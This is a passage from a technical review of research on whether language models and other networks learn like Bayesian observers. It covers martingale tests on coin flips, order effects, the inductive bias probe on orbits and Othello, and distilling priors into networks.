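Passing the test proves much less. Consider a predictor that starts at a 50% chance of heads and moves a tenth of the way towards 100% after each head and towards 0% after each tail, so the first flip takes it to 55% or 45%. If its current prediction is p, the expected change is 0.1 × [p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p] = 0, so it has the martingale property. But it predicts 49.5% after a head and then a tail, and 50.5% after a tail and then a head, whereas an ideal observer of a fixed coin would ignore the order. It also gives the thousandth flip as much weight as the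 first, so it never becomes more confident about the coin's bias. If it generates its own flips, it eventually produces only heads or only tails, because its predictions can settle only at 100% or 0%.

A perfectly Bayesian predictor can also fail this test. Suppose someone believes that a coin switches between a 75% and a 25% chance of heads, with a 2% chance of switching before each flip. If she is sure that the coin will be in its 75% state for the next flip, she forecasts a 75% chance of heads for that flip but only 53% for the fiftieth. The test therefore checks both whether the model updates by Bayes' rule and whether it assumes the process stays the same.

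### Three experiments on older models

Falck and colleagues turned the martingale property into a practical test:

1. Give the model n observed items, such as 50 coin flips, and tell it that they are independent draws from the same distribution.
2. Let it generate m more items, adding each one to the prompt before it generates the next.
3. Repeat this many times (200 in the coin experiment), shuffling the observed items each time.
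4. Compare the early generated items with the late ones, averaged over all the runs.

The first generated flip is drawn from the model's direct prediction, and later flips are drawn from its predictions after it has generated intermediate data. If the model follows Bayesian updating, the share of heads should stay the same throughout. The main statistic is the share of heads in the first half of the generated flips minus the share in the second half. Another statistic compares how strongly each flip is related to the next one and to a flip several places later. When the coin is fixed, the flips are related only through its unknown bias, so the distance between them should make no difference.

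Falck and colleagues compared both statistics with the range that contained 95% of the values from simulations of an ideal Bayesian observer. Changing the observer's prior from Beta(1,1) to the very different Beta(1,11) moved the limits of this range by only about 0.0001, so the test works on models whose priors are unknown.

The researchers tested 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some of the experiments, GPT-4. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier. The coins had a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads. When the models generated half as many flips as they had observed, most of them stayed within the Bayesian range, with GPT-4 as the main exception. When they generated twice as many, they left the range more often. The researchers also had the open models generate 1,000 flips after observing 100, and the predictions drifted steadily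 towards heads.

The test is more sensitive on longer runs, which may explain part of the difference between short and long runs. With 200 runs and a fair coin, chance alone often produces a gap of up to 2.8 percentage points between the halves of a 25-flip run, but only 1.4 points for a 100-flip run. A model that drifted by two points could therefore pass at 25 flips and fail at 100. Sensitivity can't account for the runs of 1,000 flips, where the drift itself was larger. Aswadi and colleagues mention a similar problem with TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Checking a related condition for TabPFN takes so many samples that the results have been inconclusive.

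In the second experiment, the models saw 100 numbers from a Gaussian distribution with a variance of 1 and an unknown mean, and then generated 50 more. When the true mean was −1, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the martingale property. GPT-3.5 failed in another way, because its numbers had a variance of only 0.71. An ideal observer's predictions have a variance of at least 1 under any prior over the mean, because uncertainty about the mean can only add to the known variance of the data.

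In the third experiment, each record stated in words whether a patient had a fever and whether they had a new disease, which affected 70% of patients with a fever and 30% of those without. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated from the Bayesian range. To show why this matters, Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug company that, halfway through a trial, might use a language model to simulate the remaining patients and decide whether to stop early. If the model's predictions drift, the decision could depend on how many patients it simulates.

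The researchers also tested whether the models' uncertainty shrinks at the right rate. After n flips, an ideal observer's uncertainty about a coin's bias is roughly proportional to 1/√n, so four times as many flips halve it. To estimate a model's uncertainty, the researchers calculated the share of heads in each generated run and measured how much it varied between runs. The variation shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the ideal. GPT-3.5's runs varied too little after a few observed flips and too much after many. A strong prior centred on the right answer could explain the low variation after a few flips, but it would also have kept the variation small after many.

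Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. They suspect that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow users' requests, makes the problem worse, because the only instruction-tuned models they tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, generally did worst. Two models from one company are weak evidence.

### Coin flips and forgotten evidence

More recent coin-flip experiments gave more favourable results. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) measured the probabilities that small open models gave to "heads" and "tails". Before seeing any flips, all the models favoured heads on average over 50 wordings of the prompt. Models without instruction tuning still gave heads a probability of about 60–80% when the prompt stated a different bias. Including flips in the prompt had a greater effect. Three flips brought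 the predictions much closer to the coin's true bias, although a gap remained after 100.

Gupta and colleagues studied the updates themselves using sequences of 100 flips in which the chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% halfway through. They compared the models with a Bayesian observer that gradually forgets. The observer starts with a Beta(α, β) prior and predicts heads with probability α / (α + β). After each flip, it multiplies α and β by γ, then adds 1 to α for a head or to β for a tail. This is ordinary Bayesian updating when γ is 1, but older flips gradually lose influence when γ is less than 1.

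The best-fitting values of γ ranged from 0.31 for an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 to 0.91 for an instruction-tuned Mistral. In the long run, α and β add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the forgetful observer relies on the equivalent of 1.4 to 11 flips. Ten flips after the coin changes, an observer with Llama 3.1 8B's γ of 0.88 gives heads a probability of about 39% on average, while an observer that forgets nothing still gives it about 66%.

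Gupta and colleagues describe the models' updates as broadly Bayesian and attribute most of their errors to poor priors. A memory of at most 11 flips is hard to reconcile with this account. The influence of a bad prior fades as evidence accumulates, but a predictor with such a short memory remains uncertain however many flips it sees. But the coin did change in this experiment, so a predictor that allowed for a change would have been right to discount old flips.

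The martingale test can't detect this kind of forgetting because the forgetful observer's expected change is zero for any γ. If γ is 0.9, the observer becomes, in the long run, the predictor that moves a tenth of the way towards each outcome. A model could therefore pass the test while ignoring nearly all of its evidence. The fitted values also give little support to the suspicion about instruction tuning, because tuning lowered γ for Gemma and Llama but raised it for Mistral.

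### Repeated answers to one question

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended the martingale test to multiple-choice questions. They told Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B to answer the same question repeatedly in a single response, so that each answer became part of the context for the next. Because there were only a few possible answers, they could read the exact probability of each one at every step instead of estimating it from samples.

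On a common-sense question, Llama's average probabilities shifted during roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. Kim and colleagues compare this to the early steps that statisticians discard when running a sampling procedure. They shortened the unstable phase by adding a few "seed" answers to the prompt, each obtained by asking the question separately. Fine-tuning the model to match its early predictions to its later ones also reduced the drift.

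Kim and colleagues interpret the stable probabilities as the model's true belief, but Llama's accuracy casts doubt on this:

| Benchmark | Asked once | Repeated answers | Repeated answers with five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 78.0% | 50.0% | 78.0% |
| AI2-ARC | 80.5% | 62.6% | 80.7% |
| TinyMMLU | 61.2% | 46.0% | 61.2% |

Without the seeds, the model settled on much worse answers than it gave when asked once. Stable answers also don't require a belief about the question, since a program that picked its first answer at random and repeated it forever would satisfy the martingale property exactly. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the property is necessary but not sufficient, and found that enforcing it did not always improve calibration.

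Their results don't contradict the drift that Falck and colleagues found. The coin experiments started with at least 20 observed flips, so they would have missed instability in the first few predictions. One of the main measures of drift in the multiple-choice experiments covered only the next ten answers, so it would have missed a slow change over hundreds of answers. These newer tests also used only small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest current models.

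The same approach works for models that choose actions. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) applies it to transformers that repeatedly choose between options with unknown rewards. The test records the probability of each action, lets the transformer generate further actions and rewards, and checks whether the average probability of any action has changed.

### Comparing a model with several Bayesian observers

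The martingale test can show that a model is inconsistent, but it cannot identify a consistent model's prior. To identify the prior, researchers compare the model's predictions to those of several ideal observers with different priors.

Suppose we train a network on only two coins, with a 20% and a 60% chance of heads, and then show it eight heads in ten flips. A memorising observer, whose prior contains only these two coins, is almost certain that it has the 60% coin and predicts heads with a probability of 60%. A generalising observer with a uniform prior over all coins predicts 75%. We can therefore use the network's prediction to judge which observer it resembles. This comparison works only on data for which the observers' predictions differ. If we had shown the network six heads in ten flips, the observers would have predicted 59% and 58%, and almost any network would have matched both.

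Raventós and colleagues used this design to detect their regression transformer's shift from memorising to generalising. The martingale test could not have revealed this shift, because both observers pass it. But a comparison can only show which prior fits best among those the researcher thought to include, and the result depends on which features of the predictions the researcher compares.

Aswadi and colleagues illustrate this with a regression that has two unknown weights. One observation indicates that the weights add up to roughly 1. An observer with a Gaussian prior then expects both to be near 0.5. Another observer expects one of the weights to be zero, so it expects them to be near either (1, 0) or (0, 1). For an input of (1, −1), the first observer expects a target near 0, while the second expects one near 1 or −1. Both have an average prediction of 0, so a researcher who compares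 only averages can't distinguish them.

The problem also arose in practice when Aswadi and colleagues trained transformers to predict the colours of balls drawn from urns. The recovered posteriors showed the shift, but a comparison of predictions after 16 draws did not.

Wurgaft and colleagues model the shift as a trade-off between fit and complexity. They describe a network between the two extremes as a weighted average of the observers, with weights that depend on training and not on the prompt. Such an average usually violates the martingale property, even though each observer satisfies it. In the coin example, a network that weights both observers equally predicts 67.5% after eight heads in ten flips, and then generates flips at this rate. The generalising observer treats these flips as evidence and lowers its estimate, while the memorising observer stays at about 60%. After 100 generated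 flips, the network's average prediction has fallen to about 62%. A network can therefore drift even when every observer it combines is Bayesian. In this case, comparing the network with several observers explains a failure that the martingale test could only detect.

### Order effects and their cost

A transformer receives each token's position, so reordering the examples in a prompt can change its predictions. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that this sensitivity to order rules out exact Bayesian inference on exchangeable data. They argue that it is more useful to ask how much the sensitivity harms the predictions.

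Let b be the ideal prediction, q the model's prediction for one particular order, and q̄ the average of its predictions over all orders. The extra log loss then splits into two parts:

average of KL(b ‖ q) over orders = KL(b ‖ q̄) + J

J is the extra loss from using the prediction from a single order instead of the average prediction across orders, and it is never negative. Suppose the ideal probability of heads is 50%, and the model predicts 40% for half the orders and 60% for the other half. The average prediction matches the ideal, so the first part is zero and J is 0.029 bits per flip.

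Chlon and colleagues measured the total extra loss for two Qwen2.5 models after 256 flips. It was 0.020 bits per flip for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter one. Both figures include a small adjustment that keeps every probability above zero. These losses are small, but so was the loss in the example, where the predictions varied by 20 percentage points. The smaller model's predictions were off by about four points on average, which is more than the three-point standard deviation of an ideal observer's uncertainty about the bias after 256 flips of a fair coin. An error of this size hardly affects the quality of forecasts, but it matters a lot when estimating how sure the model is.

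A good fit after 256 flips doesn't show that a model is Bayesian, because predicting the observed share of heads would fit just as well. After four flips, Bayesian updating and the observed share give different predictions, and the smaller Qwen model's order-averaged predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones by 0.134 bits. But the observed share is an easy baseline to beat, because it gives zero probability to any outcome that hasn't yet occurred.

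Chlon and colleagues traced the order effects to position information. They trained small transformers from scratch on coin flips, and those without position information gave the same predictions for every order. In the smaller Qwen model, they restarted the position numbers at the beginning of each example, which reduced the variance between orders by a factor of about 21 but slightly worsened the predictions. On a task where the first example had a special meaning, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66 nats. Language models need information about word order, so developers can't remove position information altogether.

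Averaging predictions over orderings of the data does not restore the martingale property. For example, if a model always set the probability of heads five percentage points above the observed share of heads, its predictions would not depend on order, but they would still drift towards heads.

### Misread prompts and approximate inference

Drifting predictions could also be a correct application of Bayes' rule if the models didn't treat the data as exchangeable, for example because they assigned some probability to the coin changing. Falck and colleagues tried to rule this out by stating in the prompt that the flips were independent and came from the same coin. But Gupta and colleagues found that a stated bias had little effect on the predictions of models without instruction tuning, so a statement about independence may have little effect too.

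Falck and colleagues got better evidence by fine-tuning the smaller GPT-3 on 10,000 sequences of flips, each from a coin with a fixed bias. The training data therefore gave no indication that a coin's bias could change. The fine-tuned model adhered more closely to the martingale property but still failed some of the checks, which suggests that misread prompts explain only some of the violations.

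Other errors could come from simple miscounting. *BayesBench* (2026) includes a coin task in which the user reports the flips one message at a time, then gives the total numbers of heads and tails before asking for a prediction. Errors that remain when the totals are available are unlikely to come from miscounting.

Falck and colleagues also expected some failures because a language model can at best approximate Bayesian inference. If a model had a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, 22% of 25-flip runs and 63% of 100-flip runs would contain at least one error. They therefore focused on short runs and discarded runs with unusual averages before calculating their statistics. Violations that remain after these precautions are harder to explain as occasional errors.

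How much error is acceptable depends on what the researcher wants to measure. A drift of one percentage point barely affects a forecast. But the variance of an ideal observer's posterior shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of flips observed, and after 100 flips of a fair coin it is only about 0.0024. To estimate this variance from the covariance between generated flips, a researcher needs the error in the covariance to be much smaller than 0.0024.

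### Which violations undermine an elicited prior

If order effects cancel out across random orders, they only add noise. A researcher can then remove them by shuffling the examples and averaging the results, though this takes more queries. The models' initial preference for heads is compatible with Bayesian updating because a Bayesian may start with any prior, but it could also be a preference for the word "heads".

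Systematic drift is more serious. Predictive Monte Carlo treats the share of heads in a long generated run as a draw from the model's prior. For the model that always predicts five points above the observed share, the share of heads rises by about 23 points as a run grows from 10 flips to 1,000. The recovered prior therefore depends on where the researcher stops, and averaging more runs reduces random error without correcting the drift.

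An observer that forgets earlier flips passes the martingale test because its average prediction doesn't drift, but forgetting can still distort the recovered prior. The observer's runs eventually contain only heads or only tails, so the recovered prior peaks at 0% and 100%, much like GPT-4's iterated-learning chains for coins. Researchers therefore need a separate check for forgetting, such as whether early flips in a prompt affect the prediction as much as recent ones.

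If uncertainty shrinks at the wrong rate, the apparent strength of the prior depends on how much data the prompt contains. GPT-3.5 behaved as if it had a strong prior after a few flips and a weak one after many, so no single prior fits its behavior. Researchers can check for this by comparing priors estimated from short and long prompts.

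## Fine-tuning on small tasks to reveal what a network assumes

The tests of Bayesian updating examine a network's predictions without changing its weights. A network's assumptions should also affect how it learns, because a learner with little data must rely on them to generalize. Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained new networks on a single example to see how the networks would extrapolate. If a network has already learned about some domain, researchers can study its assumptions in the same way by fine-tuning it on a small new task from that domain.

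*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) turned this kind of fine-tuning into a general test called the inductive bias probe. The probe is meant to show whether a network that predicts sequences well has learned the process that generates them. Kepler could predict where the planets would be, but only Newton's laws explained why and applied to other problems. A network might similarly predict orbits without learning anything like Newton's laws.

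### How the probe works

The probe compares a network with a proposed world model, which consists of a set of states and a rule φ that assigns each input x to a state φ(x). In the board game Othello, x could be a list of moves and φ(x) the resulting board. Different lists of moves can lead to the same board. In the simplest version of the probe, the researchers:

1. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1.
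2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on a few inputs, each with the label of its state.
3. Record the copy's predictions for other inputs.
4. Repeat with new random labels, starting from the original network each time.

Vafa and colleagues used 100 datasets of 100 examples each, and compared predictions for pairs drawn from 2,000 inputs. They did not measure accuracy, because a small dataset can be consistent with several ways of labelling the remaining states. Instead, they checked whether the predictions followed the states at all. If f_D is the function that the network computes after fine-tuning on dataset D, the two scores are

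R-IB = P[f_D(x) = f_D(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′)]

D-IB = 1 − P[f_D(x) = f_D(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)]

R-IB is the probability that the network respects state, giving the same prediction for two inputs in the same state. D-IB is the probability that it distinguishes states, giving different predictions for two inputs in different states. Both are averaged over pairs of inputs and over datasets.

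Neither score means much without the other. A network that gives the same answer to every input has a perfect R-IB of 1 but a D-IB of 0. A network that labels every input at random has a D-IB of 0.5, the same as a network that identifies every state and labels it correctly.

### A line with five positions

Vafa and colleagues first tried the probe on sequences of moves along a short line. Each move is a step left, a step right or staying put. On a line with five positions, positions 2, 3 and 4 allow all three moves, but position 1 doesn't allow a step left and position 5 doesn't allow a step right.

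Suppose that a fine-tuned network extrapolates based only on which moves are legal. Any two sequences that end at position 3 get the same prediction, so the network respects state and its R-IB is 1. But it also gives the same prediction for positions 2, 3 and 4, so it fails to distinguish them. Of the ten pairs of different positions, the three within this middle group always get the same prediction. The other seven get different predictions half the time, because the labels are random. If all pairs are equally common, the D-IB is 7 × 0.5 / 10 = 0.35.

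An oracle with access to the exact position would score 0.5, since two independent random labels differ half the time. No network could score much higher, because any labeling of five positions with 0s and 1s gives different labels to at most six of the ten pairs, which limits the D-IB to about 0.6.

The published results nevertheless include a D-IB of 0.921 for the five-position line, and the caption of the results table describes 1 as perfect. In an appendix, Vafa and colleagues say they rescaled both scores, but they give no formula. They also say that 0 is perfect and 1 is random guessing, which contradicts the caption. They may have doubled the D-IB, which would give the oracle a score of 1 and a network with constant predictions a score of 0, but this is a guess. The absolute values are therefore hard to interpret. Comparisons between networks are safer because they hold under any rescaling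 that preserves the order of the scores, and the arrows in the table indicate that higher is better.

The researchers trained five types of network to predict the next move: a transformer, an LSTM, a recurrent neural network (RNN, a simpler forerunner of the LSTM) and two versions of Mamba, a newer architecture that also carries a running memory along the sequence. On the five-position line, the move each network rated most probable was always legal. Training on the sequences raised the R-IB of all five networks, compared with untrained networks fine-tuned in the same way. It also raised the D-IB of all except the transformer.

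The trained LSTM scored 0.782 for R-IB and 0.921 for D-IB, while the transformer scored 0.483 and 0.677. Scores were high on lines with few positions and fell as the number of positions grew. So making only legal moves did not guarantee that a network would use the position when learning something new.

### Planetary orbits

In physics, states and outputs are continuous, so two predictions are hardly ever exactly equal. Vafa and colleagues therefore replaced equality with extrapolative predictability, which measures how well one can predict the fine-tuned network's output for x′ from its output for x:

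I(x, x′) = −min_h E_D[ℓ(h(f_D(x)), f_D(x′))]

Here ℓ is a loss, h is a function from a chosen family, and E_D is the average over datasets. In the orbit experiment, the family contained only h(y) = y, and ℓ was the squared error. I(x, x′) was therefore the negative of the average squared difference between the two predictions, so it was 0 if the predictions agreed in every dataset and negative otherwise.

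The researchers compare the network with an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state and learns from the same small datasets. They calculate the oracle's extrapolative predictability for each pair of inputs, group the pairs by this value, and average the network's values within each group. If the network extrapolates as the oracle does, a plot of the network's averages against the oracle's values follows the 45-degree line.

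Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets. It predicted positions in solar systems outside its training data with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then fine-tuned it on 100 small datasets whose outputs were linear functions of the Newtonian state (the bodies' relative positions, relative velocities and masses). The results were far from the 45-degree line because the network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar states.

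They also tested the network on gravitational force, which according to Newton's law is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers gave the network the correct force at 1% of the points on the orbits of the planets in our solar system and fine-tuned it to predict the rest. Its predictions were poor. An oracle that averaged the forces at the two most similar known states did well with the same data, so the data were sufficient for a learner that used the right state.

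In a larger version of this experiment, they fine-tuned the network to predict the size of the force in thousands of simulated solar systems. They then applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to five random samples of the network's predictions and got a different false law for each sample. One law made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from all five samples of the oracle's predictions.

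Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample instead of a universal one. The variety of formulas is weak evidence that the network contains several laws. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, and symbolic regression can easily return a different bad formula each time if no short formula fits a function well. The failure to recover the right law even once is better evidence that the network did not extrapolate as Newton's law requires.

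The researchers also tested three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict it at the others. Most of their answers were poor too. But the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, so a model that had learned Newton's law could still fail to recognise that it applied.

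### Othello boards and legal moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing tiles on a 64-square board. Vafa and colleagues trained the same five types of network on lists of moves from 20 million games. More than 99% of the networks' top predictions were legal moves. The researchers then applied the probe with the board as the state. They took their inputs from 210 openings that reached the same board by playing ten moves in different orders, so that a network could not score well just by recognising reordered lists.

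The table gives the scores of networks without and with training on Othello games. It then gives their accuracy after fine-tuning on the separate task of saying whether the board has more black or white tiles.

| Network | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, trained | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, trained | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 | 75.5% | 79.2% |
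| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 | 78.6% | 90.1% |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 | 81.6% | 93.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 | 82.1% | 97.0% |

Training on twenty million games left the transformer's R-IB unchanged within the margin of error and lowered its D-IB from 0.843 to 0.624. The other networks became better at respecting the board (R-IB) but worse at distinguishing boards (D-IB).

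Earlier studies seemed to show the opposite, because linear probes could decode the board from the activations of networks trained on Othello games. But as Vafa and colleagues point out, a linear probe could decode many things and can't show which one the network uses. The results also depend on how one describes the board. One study got different results when it described each tile by its colour than when it reversed the colours according to whose turn it was. The inductive bias probe avoids this problem because it depends only on whether two boards are the same.

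The two findings are compatible. A network's activations could contain the whole board even if fine-tuning on 100 examples mostly draws on other features, such as the order of the moves. R-IB is the better evidence of this, because a network whose predictions depended only on the board would have a perfect R-IB whatever else it assumed. A low D-IB is more ambiguous, because even a network that used only the board would have to guess the labels of boards missing from its 100 examples. If it also had a bias towards simple functions, it might give the same label to boards that differ by only a few tiles. That assumption would count against it when the labels are random, although it would be reasonable for most real tasks.

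### What the networks might group together

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks grouped boards by their legal moves, as in the example with the five-position line. They call this grouping the next-token coarsening of the state, because it merges states that allow the same next tokens. When they fine-tuned networks to draw the board, some drawings had tiles of the wrong colour but allowed exactly the same moves as the true board.

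They tested the idea with the probe by calculating D-IB separately for pairs of states with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. If a network extrapolated based only on legal moves, its D-IB would be 0 for pairs with the same moves. The transformer trained on Othello had a D-IB of 0.458 for those pairs and 0.625 for pairs with different moves. All five networks had a lower D-IB for pairs with the same moves, both on Othello and on the line.

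The gap is real, but it does not explain why the transformer's overall D-IB is so low. The overall D-IB is 0.624, and the D-IB for boards with different legal moves is 0.625, so different boards with the same legal moves must make up only about 1% of the pairs or less. Merging them could hardly change the overall value. Most of the transformer's failures to distinguish boards involve boards that allow different moves.

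Similarity could also produce a gap. On the line, positions 2, 3 and 4 are 1.3 steps apart on average, compared with 2.3 for the other pairs. A network that confused nearby positions would merge the middle ones more often, even if it ignored which moves were legal. Likewise, boards that allow the same moves may tend to have more tiles in common.

### Probe scores and performance on new tasks

If the probe measures something useful, networks with better scores should learn new tasks about the board more easily. Vafa and colleagues tested this with the majority task in the table and two others: whether black has more tiles in the top or bottom half of the board, and whether black has more tiles on the edge squares. They combined the two scores into the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB), report that it correlates with performance at 0.46 to 0.97, and conclude that networks with better probe scores transfer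 better.

However, they report only the size of the correlations, not their sign. Recalculating them from the published scores gives the same sizes, but a higher ratio goes with worse performance. The main reason is the untrained RNN, whose near-random labels gave it a D-IB of 0.990 and therefore a ratio of 0.228 / 0.010, or about 23. No other network's ratio is above 5. This RNN also had the lowest accuracy on the edge task, 81.6%. Without it, the correlation between the ratio and accuracy on that task changes from −0.96 to about −0.43, still in the wrong direction.

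Training on Othello games improved accuracy on the majority task for every architecture, and by 20 percentage points for the transformer. The networks evidently learned something about the board that helps with new tasks. This improvement largely didn't show up in the probe's results, perhaps because counting tiles requires only a summary of the board, while fitting random labels requires treating every board as a separate case.

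### A different explanation for the orbit results

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit transformer failed because of how its designers presented the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. Each token's embedding, the vector that represents it inside the network, starts out random. Neighbouring bins are therefore no more related at first than distant ones, and the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

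Liu and colleagues checked how well the released network had learned this. The direction in the embeddings that best matched the true coordinate had an R² of about 0.86. A circular orbit plotted this way became four fuzzy clouds, one for each quadrant. A network with positions this imprecise would struggle to calculate a force that depends on 1/r². The map could in principle be stored in a non-linear form that this method misses, but they showed that other settings produce a much better linear one.

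They studied these settings in small transformers trained on sine waves. If D is the number of training tokens and V is the number of bins, the error in the learned map was approximately

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 D^(−1.15) V^(1.33)

Halving the number of bins reduced the error by a factor of about 2.5, while doubling the data reduced it by a factor of about 2.2. Fewer bins also make the predicted positions coarser, which limits how much reducing the number of bins can help.

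Alternatively, the network can take the coordinates as continuous numbers, which already contain the map. Vafa and colleagues found that this worked less well. Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to small errors that build up as the network's predictions are fed back into its input, until the predicted planet crashes into the sun or flies away. They reduced the problem by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from imperfect inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every dataset size they tried.

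Even then, the network did not find Newton's solution by default. Which solution it found depended on its context length, the number of earlier positions it could see. For positions recorded at short, equal intervals Δt, Newtonian mechanics gives

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + (Δt)² a(t)

where a(t) is the acceleration due to gravity. The last two positions show where the planet is heading, and the acceleration shows how its path will bend. A network that can see only two positions therefore has to calculate something equivalent to the acceleration. A network that sees 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to all of them and continue the curve, as Kepler would have done.

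Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for both kinds of quantity. With a context length of 2, the probes decoded the force from the activations with an R² of about 0.999, but the shape and orientation of the ellipse with only about 0.9. With a context length of 100, the R² was about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse. Longer contexts also gave more accurate predictions, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. Training a network to predict orbits as accurately as possible can therefore favour Kepler's solution over Newton's.

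However, Liu and colleagues simplified the physics as well as the inputs. They gave every orbit the same central mass, so a planet's position alone determined its acceleration. In the original data, the heaviest stars had ten times the mass of the lightest, and two positions of a planet are not enough to determine its star's mass, so a network with a context length of 2 could not have predicted those orbits accurately.

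They also decoded activations and did not rerun the inductive bias probe. They say the original transformer's internal representations failed to encode the law of gravity, but Vafa and colleagues had measured predictions after fine-tuning. The Newtonian network might still extrapolate badly from a few examples of the force, just as the Othello networks extrapolated badly about boards. Their results explain what could have gone wrong in the original training, but don't show whether the Newtonian network would pass the probe.

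### Does the probe measure the network or the fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning changes the network that researchers want to measure, so the result may depend on how they fine-tune it. Vafa and colleagues' definition treats the network and the fine-tuning procedure as a single learning algorithm, which suits someone who plans to fine-tune the network in the same way. To find out what the network learned during its original training, researchers also need to know how much the result would change under a different procedure.

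The results can change a lot with the number of fine-tuning examples. When Vafa and colleagues increased the number of Othello examples from 10 to 500, the transformer's D-IB rose from 0.363 to 0.853 and its R-IB fell from 0.862 to 0.578. The transformer gave much the same answer to everything after ten examples, but its answers varied more after 500, even between different move sequences that led to the same board. Its R-IB was the highest of the five networks with ten examples and the third highest with 500.

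The number of fine-tuning steps mattered less for most networks. Between 50 and 500 steps, the transformer's scores hardly changed, but the RNN's R-IB fell from 0.670 to 0.550 while its D-IB rose from 0.756 to 0.868. Comparing trained and untrained networks under the same procedure, as Vafa and colleagues did, partly addresses this dependence on the procedure, but the best procedure for a trained network may not be the best for an untrained one.

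Park (2026) found in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* that the choice of task can matter even more. Park trained a transformer to answer seven kinds of geometric question about 5,075 real cities, such as how far apart two of them are or whether two lines between cities cross. The network saw only the cities' code numbers, never their coordinates. Yet when Park projected its activations onto the directions in which they varied most, without using the true coordinates, they formed a map of the world.

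Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic Ocean and fine-tuned the network on 100,000 examples of one kind of question that included them, mixed with some of the original data and a few examples of the other kinds. If the network adds the new cities to its map, it should be able to answer all seven kinds of question about them. Fine-tuning on angle questions substantially improved its answers about the new cities across all seven kinds, but after fine-tuning on distance questions, it could use the new cities only in questions about distance.

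Both versions started from the same network with the same map. A researcher who had fine-tuned it only on distances might have concluded that it had no map its tasks could share, while one who had used angles would have concluded that it did. Poor extrapolation after one kind of fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a world model, because that kind of fine-tuning may not build on a world model the network does have.

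Park could partly predict which tasks would generalise. When networks trained from scratch on two different tasks developed similar activations, fine-tuning the joint network on one of these tasks tended to help more with the other. Surprisingly, properties of the individual tasks still affected fine-tuning even though the joint network had learned all seven tasks together and had a shared map.

### Giving a network a known prior

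One way to check what fine-tuning reveals is to fine-tune a network whose inductive bias is already known. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) tried to create such a network by transferring a chosen prior into it, a method they call inductive bias distillation.

Their prior covered formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. The language AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on, for example, follows the rule "repeat AB one or more times". The prior builds rules out of a small number of basic operations, such as joining strings, choosing between them and repeating them. The fewer operations a rule needs, the more probable the language. McCoy and Griffiths transferred this prior into an LSTM by meta-learning:

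1. Draw a language from the prior, and draw two sets of strings from the language.
2. Train a copy of the network on one set to predict the next symbol.
3. Measure the copy's errors on the other set.
4. Adjust the original network's starting weights so that a new copy trained in the same way would make fewer errors.

After many rounds, the starting weights should suit any language that the prior makes likely. McCoy and Griffiths then trained the network on 56 languages it had not seen, using between 1 and 10,000 strings. They compared it with an ordinary LSTM and with a Bayesian model by Yang and Piantadosi, which searches explicitly for a rule. The ordinary LSTM needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian model to reach the same score. The distilled network learned almost as efficiently as the Bayesian model and took at most 2.5 minutes per language, while the Bayesian model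 took between one minute and seven days. In *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024) applied the same approach to learning concepts from a few examples.

The distilled network could also learn from data that were too complex for the Bayesian model. McCoy and Griffiths trained it on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to their children and measured its perplexity, which is lower when a network predicts the next word better. With all the data, distillation reduced the perplexity only from 19.75 to 19.67. For a much smaller network trained on one thirty-second of the data, it reduced the perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2. A prior should matter more when there are fewer data, but distillation hardly helped large networks trained on very little text. McCoy and Griffiths suggest that these networks needed more English to adapt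 weights tuned for formal languages.

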